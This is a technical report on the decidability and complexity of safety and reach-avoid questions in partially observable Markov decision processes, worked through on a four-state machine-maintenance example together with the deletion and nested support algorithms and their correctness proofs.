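# Deciding safety in partially observable Markov decision processes

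## POMDPs, beliefs and the safety questions that can be asked

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without directly seeing the true state of its surroundings. At each step the agent picks an action. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal the new state, partly reveal it, or give no information about it. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965 for operations research, and it spread through artificial intelligence after a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including robot navigation with noisy sensors, treatment planning under an uncertain diagnosis, and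 dialogue systems that infer what a user wants.

Most of those applications maximise a finite-horizon or discounted sum of rewards. Discounting gives later events geometrically less weight. A safety guarantee, however, has to cover the whole infinite run without discounting, because a robot falling down the stairs is as much a failure at step one million as at step one. This makes the mathematics much harder, and some natural questions about safety are undecidable.

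### The model, and a machine to try it on

A POMDP consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a finite set $O$ of observations, and a transition function $T$. The number $T(o, s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces observation $o$. A state is absorbing if no action can lead out of it.

The running example is a machine with four states: good, worn, broken and done. Broken is the unsafe state. Done, meaning that the job is complete, is the target. Both are absorbing, and the agent sees them when they occur. Good and worn look alike, since in either case the agent sees only that the machine still works. The actions have these effects:

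| Action | On a good machine | On a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Run | stays good (0.9) or becomes worn (0.1) | stays worn (0.5) or breaks (0.5) |
| Service | breaks | becomes good |
| Finish | goes to done | breaks |
| Inspect | no change | no change |

So the agent has to service a worn machine before finishing, and must not service a good one. It must therefore tell the two apart, which depends on the inspection action. We consider three versions of the problem. In the first, inspection is absent and the agent has only the other three actions. In the second, inspection is exact, and its reading of "looks good" or "looks worn" is always right. In the third, inspection is noisy, and each reading is correct with probability 0.85, independently of earlier readings.

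The definition above attaches observations to transitions because the reading depends on the action. Many papers instead attach one fixed observation to each state. The choice hardly matters, because the two conventions are polynomially equivalent, as Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) note in *Revelations*. They add that moving to the state-based form enlarges the state space by a factor linear in the number of observations. For the machine, the translation would store the last reading in the state, so "worn, and the last reading was 'looks good'" would be a separate state.

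The agent can base its decisions only on the observable history, the sequence of its past actions and the observations that followed them. A policy, which many papers call a strategy, maps each observable history to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. If two runs have produced the same observable history, the policy must treat them identically, even if the machine is good in one and worn in the other. A policy may use the entire past, so its memory can grow without limit. Deterministic policies are as powerful in POMDPs as randomised ones, by an earlier proof that Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) cite in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*.

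### Beliefs and belief supports

An observable history can be long, but for predicting the future the agent can compress it into a belief, the probability distribution over states given the actions and observations so far. If the current belief is $b$ and the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{a,o}(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\, T(o, s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_{s} b(s)\, T(o, s'' \mid s, a)}$$

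The numerator is the probability of landing in $s'$ and seeing $o$. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the agent knows that the machine is good and runs it once. A good machine cannot break in a single run, so the new belief is 0.9 for good and 0.1 for worn. The agent runs it again and sees that it still works. The numerators are now $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for good and $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ for worn. They add up to 0.95 because the machine had a 0.05 probability of breaking, which the agent would have noticed. Dividing by 0.95 gives about 0.853 for good and 0.147 for worn. If a noisy inspection now reads "looks worn", the same formula gives 0.505 for good and 0.495 for worn.

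The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. It has its own update, which ignores the sizes of the probabilities and asks only which transitions are possible. From support $B$, after action $a$ and observation $o$, the next support is

$$\{\, s' : T(o, s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

In the calculation above, the support was {good} at the start and {good, worn} after the first run. Neither the second run nor the noisy reading changed it. An exact inspection would have reduced it to either {good} or {worn}.

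Supports are cruder than beliefs, but they are useful because a POMDP with $n$ states has only finitely many of them, at most $2^n - 1$. This bound grows quickly, reaching about a trillion for 40 states. Because broken and done are visible, the machine has just five supports: {good}, {worn}, {good, worn}, {broken} and {done}. In contrast, an agent that keeps inspecting the machine can pass through infinitely many beliefs while the support stays the same, since each noisy reading of "looks good" multiplies the odds of good against worn by $0.85/0.15 = 17/3$.

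In the 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, "belief" means the set of possible states, which this report calls the belief support. A theorem about "belief-based" policies in that tradition therefore concerns policies that do not depend on the probabilities of those states.

### Three objectives

An objective is a requirement on the infinite run. The safety objective requires that the run never enter an unsafe state. The reachability objective requires that it eventually enter a target state. The reach-avoid objective requires that it enter a target state without entering an unsafe state first.

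The notation for safety objectives can mislead, because papers use opposite conventions. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) specifies the set of states in which the run must stay, while Belly and colleagues specify the set it must avoid.

For the machine, safety means never entering the broken state. Reach-avoid means reaching the done state without passing through broken, which is the same as reaching done because the machine cannot leave broken. The same reduction works in general if the unsafe states are made absorbing, as *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) does from the outset. A run that reaches the target then cannot have passed through an unsafe state.

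Safety alone is sometimes too easy to satisfy. If the machine has an inspect action of either kind, an agent that inspects forever never breaks anything, but it also never gets any work done. A reach-avoid objective rules out this policy.

### How likely is likely enough

Fix an objective and an initial belief. There are then several ways to ask whether the agent can achieve the objective:

- The almost-sure question asks whether some policy achieves it with probability exactly one.
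- The positive question asks whether some policy achieves it with probability above zero.
- The limit-sure question asks whether, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy achieves it with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The policy may be a different one for each $\varepsilon$.
- The threshold question comes with a number $\lambda$ strictly between zero and one, and asks whether some policy achieves the objective with probability above $\lambda$.

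The literature calls the first three questions qualitative and the last one quantitative. All four relate to the value of the objective, which is the supremum over all policies of the probability of achieving it. For the safety objective, this is called the safety value. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) notes that the limit-sure question is the same as asking whether the value equals one.

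The differences show up on the machine if the agent takes it over after one run from good, with belief 0.9 for good and 0.1 for worn. In the version without inspection, finishing at once reaches done with probability 0.9 and breaks the machine with probability 0.1. No plan does better. As long as the machine works, the agent sees only that it works, and running forever breaks it with probability one, so the only plans to compare are those that run some number of times and then either finish or service. After $n$ further runs, the machine is intact and good with probability $0.9 \times 0.9^n$, and intact and worn with probability at most 0.151. Finishing avoids a break only if the machine is good, and servicing only if it is worn. Finishing at once, with $n = 0$, is therefore best, and the safety value is exactly 0.9.

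For this machine, the answer to the positive safety question is therefore yes, and the answer to the almost-sure and limit-sure questions is no. For the quantitative question, a threshold of 0.8 gives yes. A threshold of exactly 0.9 gives no, because no policy gets above it, but it would give yes if the question said "at least". Papers differ on this wording, and the 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues uses "at least". "Above" is the cleaner choice because the value exceeds $\lambda$ exactly when some policy does. "At least $\lambda$" could mean that some policy attains $\lambda$ or only that the value is at least $\lambda$, and these differ when the value equals $\lambda$ and policies can approach it but not attain it.

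The noisy inspection produces such a case for reach-avoid from the same starting belief, where the odds of good against worn are 9 to 1. One reading of "looks good" raises the odds to 51 to 1, two to 289 to 1, and three to about 1,638 to 1. An agent can keep inspecting until the odds for one of the two conditions pass 999 to 1, which eventually happens with probability one. It then finishes if that condition is good, or services and finishes if it is worn, and reaches done with probability at least 0.999. Raising the threshold brings this probability arbitrarily close to one, so the answer to the limit-sure question is yes.

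But no policy reaches done with probability 1, so the answer to the almost-sure question is no. Whenever the agent stops inspecting, the machine could still be either good or worn. Run and finish can each break a worn machine, and service breaks a good one, so every choice carries some risk. If the agent never stops inspecting, it never reaches done. If inspection were exact, the answer would be yes, with a policy two or three actions long.

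This gap between limit-sure and almost-sure exists for reachability but not for safety. If no policy is safe with probability one, then every policy has some probability of reaching an unsafe state within a bounded number of steps, and that probability cannot be made arbitrarily small.

For reachability, "almost-sure" is also weaker than "sure". Suppose the machine is known to be good and the agent tosses a coin before each step, finishing on heads and inspecting on tails. The agent reaches done with probability one, although it could toss tails forever. Junges and colleagues allow such runs as long as their total probability is zero. For safety, "almost-sure" and "sure" are equivalent, because any run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability.

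"Quantitative" often also refers to computing the value up to a chosen error, which is how Asadi and colleagues use the term. This differs from comparing the value with a threshold, because if we know only that the safety value is within 0.01 of 0.9, we cannot tell whether it exceeds 0.9.

For almost-sure safety and reach-avoid, only the support of the belief matters, not its exact probabilities. Junges and colleagues state for reach-avoid that if some policy wins almost surely from one belief, some policy also wins almost surely from every other belief with the same support. A belief support is called winning if some policy achieves the objective almost surely from it, and the winning region is the set of all winning supports. In the machine without inspection, {good, worn} is not winning whether the chance of wear is one in ten or one in a million, although the answer to a threshold question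 would depend on that difference.

Winning regions are used directly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions. A shield blocks any action that would violate a safety requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives learning agents shields that allow an action only if every belief support that can follow it is still winning.

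### What the complexity terms mean

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Here the input is a complete description of a POMDP, an initial belief and, where needed, a threshold. If a question is undecidable, no program can answer it correctly for every input, however much computing power is available. We can still settle particular cases, as we did for one machine by calculating the 0.9 above.

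Decidable questions differ in how much time and memory they take to answer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and computer scientists usually treat this as the line between feasible and infeasible. A question is PSPACE-complete if an algorithm can answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and if it is at least as hard as every other question that can be answered this way. Almost all computer scientists believe that such questions need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. The standard POMDP example is deciding whether a policy can achieve a given sum of rewards over a finite horizon, which Fijalkow and colleagues recall is PSPACE-complete.

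An EXPTIME-complete question can be solved in exponential time, roughly $2$ to the power of a polynomial in the input size, and is at least as hard as every other question solvable in that time. Some of those questions provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so an EXPTIME-complete question has none either. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular POMDPs can be far easier.

### The same questions with full observation

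If the agent sees the state at every step, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the almost-sure and positive questions for safety and reachability all take polynomial time to decide, as the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues sets out. Computing the exact value also takes polynomial time, and is enough to decide every threshold question. The same paper shows that almost-sure safety is EXPTIME-complete when the agent sees only observations.

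Partial observation also creates a need for memory. In an MDP, the best action for these objectives depends only on the current state. For the machine with full observation, the rule "service if worn, finish if good" is enough to reach done with probability one.

The polynomial-time method is linear programming, the minimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. For reach-avoid on an MDP, give each state $s$ an unknown $x_s \geq 0$, with $x_s = 1$ for target states and $x_s = 0$ for unsafe ones. Then minimise the sum of all the unknowns subject to

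$$x_s \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{s'} \quad \text{for every other state } s \text{ and every action } a,$$

where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$. The solution gives the reach-avoid value of every state. For the machine, finish forces $x_{\text{good}} \geq x_{\text{done}} = 1$, and service forces $x_{\text{worn}} \geq x_{\text{good}}$, so both values are one. A POMDP also becomes fully observable if one treats its beliefs as the states, and the same inequalities hold there. But that program has one unknown for every belief, and with a noisy inspection there are infinitely many.

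## Deciding whether a policy can stay safe with probability one

Almost-sure safety depends only on the belief support, and a POMDP has finitely many supports, so an algorithm can decide it by deleting nodes from a finite graph.

### The deletion procedure

The nodes of the graph are belief supports. Let $B_{a,o}$ be the support that follows $B$ after action $a$ and observation $o$, computed with the support update given earlier. Starting from the initial support, we apply the update for every action and every observation that can follow it, then repeat this for each new support until no more appear. We call a support safe if it contains no unsafe state, because if it contains even one, the agent may already have failed.

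The procedure has three steps:

1. Let $W_0$ be the set of all safe supports in the graph.
2. Go through the supports in $W_i$. Keep a support if it has at least one action whose every possible successor is in $W_i$, and delete it otherwise. The supports that remain form $W_{i+1}$.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, the second step is

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, B \in W_i : \text{for some } a, \;\; B_{a,o} \in W_i \text{ for every } o \text{ that can follow } a \text{ in } B \,\}.$$

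The order is "for some action, for every observation" because the agent picks the action but must be ready for any observation that might follow. A support can remain after the first round and be deleted later, once the procedure has deleted the supports that its actions lead to. There are at most $2^n - 1$ supports, and every round except the last deletes at least one, so the procedure always stops, in exponential time at worst.

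The remaining set $W$ is the winning region. An action is permitted in a support $B \in W$ if every support it can lead to is also in $W$.

The construction comes from two-player games in which one player cannot see the whole position, where John Reif used it in 1984. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) extended it from safety to a much wider class of objectives. In those games an opponent chooses the next state. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues applies the method to POMDPs by replacing chance with an opponent who may pick any transition of positive probability, which is valid for almost-sure safety. It also covers unsafe states that the agent cannot see, which the 2007 paper excludes. If a support would mix safe and unsafe states, the 2009 paper splits it into a safe part and an unsafe part and treats both as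 possible successors. This gives the same answer as discarding the mixed support, because both versions rule out the action that led there.

### Why the procedure is correct

Suppose first that the initial support is in $W$. If the agent tracks the current support and always takes a permitted action, every later support is also in $W$. The true state always belongs to the current support, and no support in $W$ contains an unsafe state. So no run reaches an unsafe state, not even a run of probability zero.

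For the converse, suppose that some policy stays safe with probability one from a belief with support $B$. We show that the procedure never deletes $B$. Let $V$ be the set of all supports that occur with positive probability under this policy, including $B$ itself. No support in $V$ contains an unsafe state, because the process would then be in that state with positive probability. Take any support in $V$, a history that produces it with positive probability, and an action that the policy may take after that history. Every possible successor support occurs with positive probability, so it is also in $V$. Each member of $V$ is therefore safe and has an action whose successors all lie in $V$. The procedure cannot delete a first member of $V$, because until then all the successors under that action remain. So it deletes no member of $V$, including $B$.

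This also proves that almost-sure and sure safety are equivalent. The proof of the converse needs only a policy that is safe with probability one, and the first half then gives a policy that is safe on every run.

The converse also shows that a policy that is safe with probability one takes only permitted actions. The policies that take only permitted actions are therefore exactly those that are safe with probability one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) calls a set of policies described by permitted actions a permissive policy, and defines a shield as a permissive policy whose members all win.

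### What the answer depends on

The procedure depends only on which probabilities are zero. Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) give this as one reason to study qualitative questions, because the answers are robust to errors in the transition probabilities.

The robustness ends when the model is wrong about which transitions have probability zero. If the model includes a transition that cannot happen, the result is at worst too cautious, because every real run is also a run of the model, but if it leaves out a transition that can happen, the guarantee is void. Including every remote possibility can leave the agent with nothing useful to do. For example, if a good machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking during a run, an agent that has to be safe with probability one can never run it, however well the agent can inspect it.

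Treating chance as an opponent can also simplify the computation. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) studies agents that see the current state but do not know which of several environments, each with its own transition probabilities, they are in. This is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, and its supports record which environments are still possible. Some transitions can occur in only some of the environments, so seeing such a transition rules out the environments where it cannot occur. The paper's algorithm first solves the smaller problem that remains after each such transition and marks the transition as winning or losing. It then merges all the environments into one ordinary MDP, as if the environment could change at every step. This gives the correct answer for almost-sure safety, though it would badly distort the problem for most other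 objectives.

Every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, as Junges and colleagues and the 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues both prove. The same policy works for the subset because any run that could start there could also start in the larger set. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning supports. The algorithm in the 2007 paper does this without first building the support graph. It keeps a collection of state sets, none of which contains another. In each round, it computes the largest sets for which some action ensures that, whatever the observation, the new support lies within a set already in the collection.

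The union of two winning supports, however, need not be winning. The machine has an example.

### The machine with and without inspection

We start with the version without inspection and take all five supports as nodes. The support {broken} is unsafe, so $W_0$ consists of {good}, {worn}, {good, worn} and {done}.

In the first round, the procedure deletes the support {good, worn} because it has no acceptable action. Running or finishing may break the machine if it is worn, and servicing breaks it if it is good. The procedure keeps {good} because it has two acceptable actions. Finish leads to {done}, and run leads to {good, worn}, which was still in $W_0$. It also keeps {worn} because service leads to {good}.

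In the second round, run is no longer acceptable in {good}, because it can lead to {good, worn}, which the first round removed. Finish is still acceptable, so {good} remains. {worn} remains because service is still acceptable there, and {done} remains too. The procedure stops because this round removes nothing. The only acceptable action is finish in {good} and service in {worn}. {good, worn} is not winning, although {good} and {worn} both are.

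With inspection of either kind, every safe support survives, because inspecting never damages the machine. The permitted actions in the three versions are:

| Support | No inspection | Exact inspection | Noisy inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| {good} | finish | run, finish, inspect | run, finish, inspect |
| {worn} | service | service, inspect | service, inspect |
| {good, worn} | none (deleted) | inspect | inspect |
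| {done} | all | all | all |

The last two columns are identical, but the two machines are very different to work with. With exact inspection, the agent can run the machine, inspect it, service it if it is worn, and repeat this indefinitely without ever breaking it.

With noisy inspection, an agent that knows the machine is good may also run it once. The support is then {good, worn}, where the only permitted action is inspect. A noisy reading never changes that support, so the agent must keep inspecting forever, even after a thousand readings of "looks good" in a row. It stays safe but never finishes the job. It could have completed the job with certainty by finishing at the start, when it knew the machine was good. Running and finishing both satisfy the safety objective, however, so run remains permitted.

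### Why near-certainty is not a separate case

For the machine with noisy inspection, the limit-sure and almost-sure questions had different answers for reach-avoid. For safety, the two questions always have the same answer, because no safety value can lie in a certain interval just below one.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011) prove this in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* for probabilistic automata, which correspond to POMDPs whose observations give no information. A policy is then an infinite sequence of actions, and it produces a single sequence of supports. Let $n$ be the number of states and $p$ the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose a sequence of actions, starting from a known state, stays safe with probability above $1 - p^{2^n}$. Any path to an unsafe state within the first $2^n$ steps would have probability at least $p^{2^n}$,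 so all the supports in this stretch must be safe. There are fewer than $2^n$ different supports, so one of them must occur twice. After the second occurrence, the agent can forever repeat the actions it took between the two. The supports then cycle through safe sets, so the agent is safe with certainty.

This proof does not cover POMDPs in general, because when actions depend on observations, the supports branch and there is no single sequence to repeat. The deletion rounds supply the step that this proof lacks in the general case.

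Suppose the agent starts in a known state $s$, and the procedure deletes $\{s\}$ in round $r$. (If $s$ is unsafe, there is nothing to prove.) Each support that contains an unsafe state gets the number 0, and every other deleted support gets the number of the round in which it was deleted. A support with a positive number was deleted because each of its actions had a possible successor with a smaller number. So under any deterministic policy, there is always a possible observation that lowers the number until it reaches 0. After at most $r$ such observations, the support contains an unsafe state.

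By the definition of the support update, that unsafe state has a predecessor in the previous support, from which the policy's action can lead to it with the observation used in that update. Repeating this argument gives a path from $s$ to the unsafe state with at most $r$ transitions. Each transition has probability at least $p$, where $p$ is now the smallest positive value of $T(o, s' \mid s, a)$, so the policy fails with probability at least $p^r$.

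If the policy is randomised, the probability of the path is also multiplied by the policy's probabilities of choosing those actions, which can be arbitrarily small. But *Randomness for Free* (2010) shows that a randomised policy in a POMDP behaves like a deterministic policy drawn at random before the run begins. Every deterministic policy fails with probability at least $p^r$, so every randomised policy does too.

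Every round up to $r$ deletes at least one support, so $r$ is less than $2^n$. Whenever $\{s\}$ is not winning, we get

$$\text{safety value from } s \;\leq\; 1 - p^{\,r} \;\leq\; 1 - p^{\,2^n}.$$

So if the safety value is above $1 - p^{2^n}$, it equals one, and some policy attains it. The limit-sure and almost-sure questions therefore have the same answer. If the agent starts with a belief instead of a known state, the path begins in some state of the belief's support, so we multiply $p^r$ by the smallest positive probability in the belief. This makes the gap smaller, but it is still positive.

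For the machine's values, $n = 4$ and $p = 0.1$, the bound is $1 - 10^{-16}$, which is about as close to one as a double-precision number can get without equaling it. With five states, the gap shrinks to $10^{-32}$. Simulation wouldn't help either, because a policy that fails once in $10^{16}$ runs will look perfect in any practical test. Numerical estimates therefore can't reliably show whether the probability equals one, but the deletion procedure decides this exactly.

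The bound is very pessimistic. If at least one of the four states is unsafe, at most seven supports are safe, so $r$ is at most 7 and the gap is at least $10^{-7}$. In most models the gap will be larger. For example, if we also remove finish from the machine without inspection, only run and service are left. The procedure deletes {good, worn} in the first round, {good} in the second and {worn} in the third. For a machine that starts good, the argument gives a lower bound of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on the probability of failure within two steps. The true minimum is 0.05, achieved by running twice.

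### Staying safe with positive probability

Treating the support graph as an ordinary, fully observed MDP, with the supports as its states, can give the wrong answer to the positive question. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues shows this with a four-state example.

The example has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only one action. State 3 is unsafe and can be observed, while the other three states all produce the same observation. From 0, the process moves to 1 or 2. From 1, it either stays or moves to 3. States 2 and 3 are absorbing. If both random choices are fair coin tosses, the process moves from 0 to 2 with probability one half and remains safe. Otherwise it moves to 1 and eventually reaches 3 with probability one. The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.5.

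In the support graph, {0} leads to {1, 2}. From {1, 2}, the next support is either {1, 2} again or {3}. If we treat this graph as an MDP, each step from {1, 2} has the same positive probability of leading to {3}. The process therefore reaches {3} with probability one, and the answer to the positive question in this MDP is no.

The mistake is to give that step a fixed probability. The longer the process survives, the more likely it is to be in state 2, and the smaller the risk becomes. With fair coins, the risk is $1/4$ on the first step from {1, 2}, then $1/6$, $1/10$ and $1/18$. It falls so quickly that the probability of surviving all the steps is

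$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} \cdot \tfrac{17}{18} \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The support graph can give a wrong answer only when that answer is no. If the answer is yes, the agent can reach a winning support with positive probability and stay safe from there.

The correct method looks for individual states instead of whole supports. Call a state $s$ winning if the support $\{s\}$ is winning, which means that an agent that knew it was in $s$ could stay safe with certainty. The method has two steps:

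1. Run the deletion procedure on a graph that contains $\{s\}$ for every safe state $s$, together with all the supports that can follow.
2. Look for a path of possible transitions, through safe states only, from some state in the initial support to a winning state. The answer is yes exactly when there is one.

The second step ignores observations. In the example, state 2 is winning and the path from 0 to 2 has one step, so the answer is yes. An agent that starts in 0 never reaches the support {2}, because it can never rule out state 1. A graph built only from the initial support would not contain {2}, so the first step adds all the one-state supports.

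If such a path exists, the agent can play its actions in order, whatever it observes. It then acts as if it knew it was in the winning state $s$, and tracks supports starting from $\{s\}$. If this assumption is true, the agent stays safe forever. The assumption is true with positive probability, which is all the positive question requires. If it is false, a later observation may contradict it, and the agent can then take any action.

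Now suppose there is no such path. As long as the run is safe, its true state is not winning. The gap proved above then applies at every moment. Whatever the agent does next, and even if someone told it the true state, it enters an unsafe state within the next $2^n$ steps with probability at least $p^{2^n}$. The probability of surviving $k$ such blocks of steps is at most

$$\left(1 - p^{\,2^n}\right)^k,$$

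which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Every policy therefore fails with probability one.

The proof in the 2009 paper uses blocks of $n$ steps, which is too short. A counterexample has three hidden loops of 2, 3 and 5 states. The first step puts the agent at the start of one of them, and it cannot tell which. There are three actions, one named after each loop. Each action moves the agent one state along the loop it is in, except that the action named after a loop leads to the unsafe state when taken in that loop's last state. The agent can stay safe by choosing, at each step, the action named after a loop whose last state it cannot be in. This works until the agent could be in the last state of any of the three loops, which first happens after 30 steps. With the start and the unsafe state, the model has $n = 12$ states, yet the agent can be certain of surviving 30 steps but not 31. The theorem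 still holds, because blocks of any fixed length lead to the same conclusion.

On the machine without inspection, the good state is winning because the agent can finish at once. The method therefore agrees with the safety value of 0.9 calculated earlier. If we also remove finish, neither good nor worn is winning, and every policy breaks the machine with probability one, so the safety value falls from 0.9 to zero.

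*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) uses the same effect of repetition in a proof. The proof takes a POMDP with a safety objective and adds, among other things, a chance at every step that the process returns to its initial state. If the agent can stay safe with probability one in the original, it still can in the new model. Otherwise each restart gives it another chance to fail, and it fails with probability one. The safety value of the new model is therefore one in the first case and zero in the second, however close to one the original value was.

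A policy that bets on a state has to remember what it assumed, and the true support cannot stand in for that memory. The 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues has an example with six safe states that look alike and a visible, absorbing unsafe state. The first step leads to each of the six with probability $1/6$. After that, the two actions have these effects:

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
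| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X, Z or unsafe (1/3 each) | X, Z or unsafe (1/3 each) |
| Y′ | X′, Z′ or unsafe (1/3 each) | X′, Z′ or unsafe (1/3 each) |

Until the agent fails, the support consists of all six states, whatever actions the agent takes. A policy that depends only on the support must therefore choose the same action every time, or draw from the same random mixture. Under any such policy, the agent keeps returning to Y or Y′ until it fails, which happens with probability one.

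An agent that alternates between a and b, starting with a, does much better. If it starts in X, it moves back and forth between X and X′ forever, and if it starts in Z′, it does the same between Z′ and Z. Neither loop includes Y or Y′. From each of the other four states, it ends up in one of these loops with probability one half. Its probability of staying safe is therefore $2/3$, and it only has to remember which action comes next.

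## Deciding whether a goal can be reached safely with probability one

Under the safety objective, an agent with noisy inspection can run a good machine once and then inspect it forever. A reach-avoid objective rules this out. An algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves a reach-avoid objective with probability one by adding a second search to each round of the deletion procedure. The algorithm has to track the true state as well as the belief support.

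### The nested algorithm

The algorithm makes the unsafe and target states absorbing. It then works with pairs $(s, B)$, where $B$ is a possible support and $s$ is one of its states. The agent knows the support, so $B$ determines which actions are acceptable, while the actual state $s$ determines where those actions can lead.

1. Let $W_0$ be the set of all safe supports that can arise.
2. Call an action permitted in $B$ if every support it can lead to is in $W_i$. Draw an arrow from $(s, B)$ to $(s', B_{a,o})$ whenever $a$ is permitted in $B$ and $T(o, s' \mid s, a) > 0$.
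3. Search backwards along the arrows from all pairs whose state is a target. Keep $B$ if the search finds $(s, B)$ for every state $s$ in $B$, and delete it otherwise. The remaining supports form $W_{i+1}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

The deletion step must be repeated because deleting one support can make actions unacceptable at others, and those actions may have been needed to reach the target from supports that remain. The final set $W$ is the largest set of safe supports from which the agent can reach the target with positive probability, whatever the true state, using only actions that never lead out of the set.

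A POMDP with $n$ states has at most $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ pairs. Each round searches a graph of that size, and there are at most $2^n$ rounds, so the algorithm takes exponential time at worst.

### Why a positive chance is enough

The algorithm checks only that the agent can reach the target with positive probability. This is enough for the agent to reach it with probability one, because the agent keeps getting new chances and the probability of success on each one never falls below a fixed positive bound.

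Suppose the initial support is in $W$. Let the agent choose at random among the permitted actions, each with equal probability. Its support then stays in $W$, so it never enters an unsafe state. From every pair, some path of arrows leads to a target. The shortest such path visits no pair twice, so it has at most $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of pairs. If there are $m$ actions and $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability, each step has probability at least $p/m$. The agent therefore reaches the target within $N$ steps with probability at least

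$$q = \left(\frac{p}{m}\right)^{N}.$$

If the process doesn't reach the target within $N$ steps, it is at some other pair whose support is still in $W$, so the same bound applies. The probability of missing the target in $k$ successive blocks of $N$ steps is therefore at most $(1-q)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

For the converse, suppose that some policy wins almost surely from a belief with support $B$, and let $V$ be the set of supports that occur with positive probability under it. As in the proof for safety, every support in $V$ is safe, and every action the policy takes there leads only to supports in $V$. Take any support $B'$ in $V$, a history that produces it, and any state $s$ in $B'$. After this history, the true state is $s$ with positive probability. If the policy could not reach a target from there, it would fail with positive probability, so some path under the policy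 leads from $(s, B')$ to a target. All the actions on that path keep the support in $V$. The algorithm therefore deletes no member of $V$ while all of $V$ remains, so it never deletes any of them, and it keeps $B$.

A policy that reaches the goal with probability one may still take a very long time to do so. The expected time is at most $N/q$ steps, and since $N$ can be exponential in $n$, this bound can be doubly exponential. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, study the lowest expected cost of reaching a target almost surely when every step has a positive integer cost. They prove a doubly exponential upper bound and a matching lower bound, so a doubly exponential cost is sometimes unavoidable.

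Taking only permitted actions keeps the agent safe but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the goal. An agent in {good} could inspect forever, since inspecting never leads out of the winning region. Junges and colleagues therefore require fairness, meaning that the agent takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support that keeps recurring. They state that every fair policy restricted to permitted actions achieves the objective.

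This claim does not hold for all deterministic policies. A counterexample is the six-state example from the end of the previous section, with its visible absorbing state as the target instead of an unsafe state. An agent that picks a or b by coin toss reaches the target with probability one. An agent that alternates between a and b also counts as fair, because it takes both actions infinitely often while its support consists of the same six states. But with probability $2/3$ it ends up in a loop that never includes Y or Y′, so it reaches the target with probability only $1/3$.

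The proof above requires the stronger condition that, at every step, each permitted action has at least some fixed positive probability. A learning agent satisfies this condition if it keeps exploring at a constant rate, but may not if its exploration fades to zero.

### Where tracking supports alone fails

If we skip the pairs, treat the support graph as an ordinary MDP, and ask whether the agent can almost surely reach a support that consists of target states, we can wrongly get either a yes or a no. Junges and colleagues nevertheless present this as an equivalent form of the problem.

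The first error is answering yes when the correct answer is no. In the earlier four-state example, the process moves from 0 to either 1 or 2, stays in 2 forever, and eventually moves from 1 to the visible state 3. Suppose 3 is now the target. Treated as an MDP, the support graph again reaches {3} with probability one, but the real process gets stuck in 2 half the time. Tracking pairs of a state and a support avoids this error, because no path leads from (2, {1, 2}) to a target. The algorithm deletes {1, 2} in the first round and {0} in the second.

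Once the agent has chosen the action, an arrow between pairs has a fixed probability but a step between supports does not, so the proof above works for pairs but not for supports.

The second error is a false no, which arises when the agent cannot see the target. Belly and colleagues give a two-state POMDP in which the process starts in $q_0$ and almost surely reaches $q_1$, but the agent always receives the same observation. After the first step the support is always $\{q_0, q_1\}$, so the agent never learns that it has reached $q_1$. If $q_1$ is the target, a test that waits for the support $\{q_1\}$ returns no, even though the agent reaches the target with probability one.

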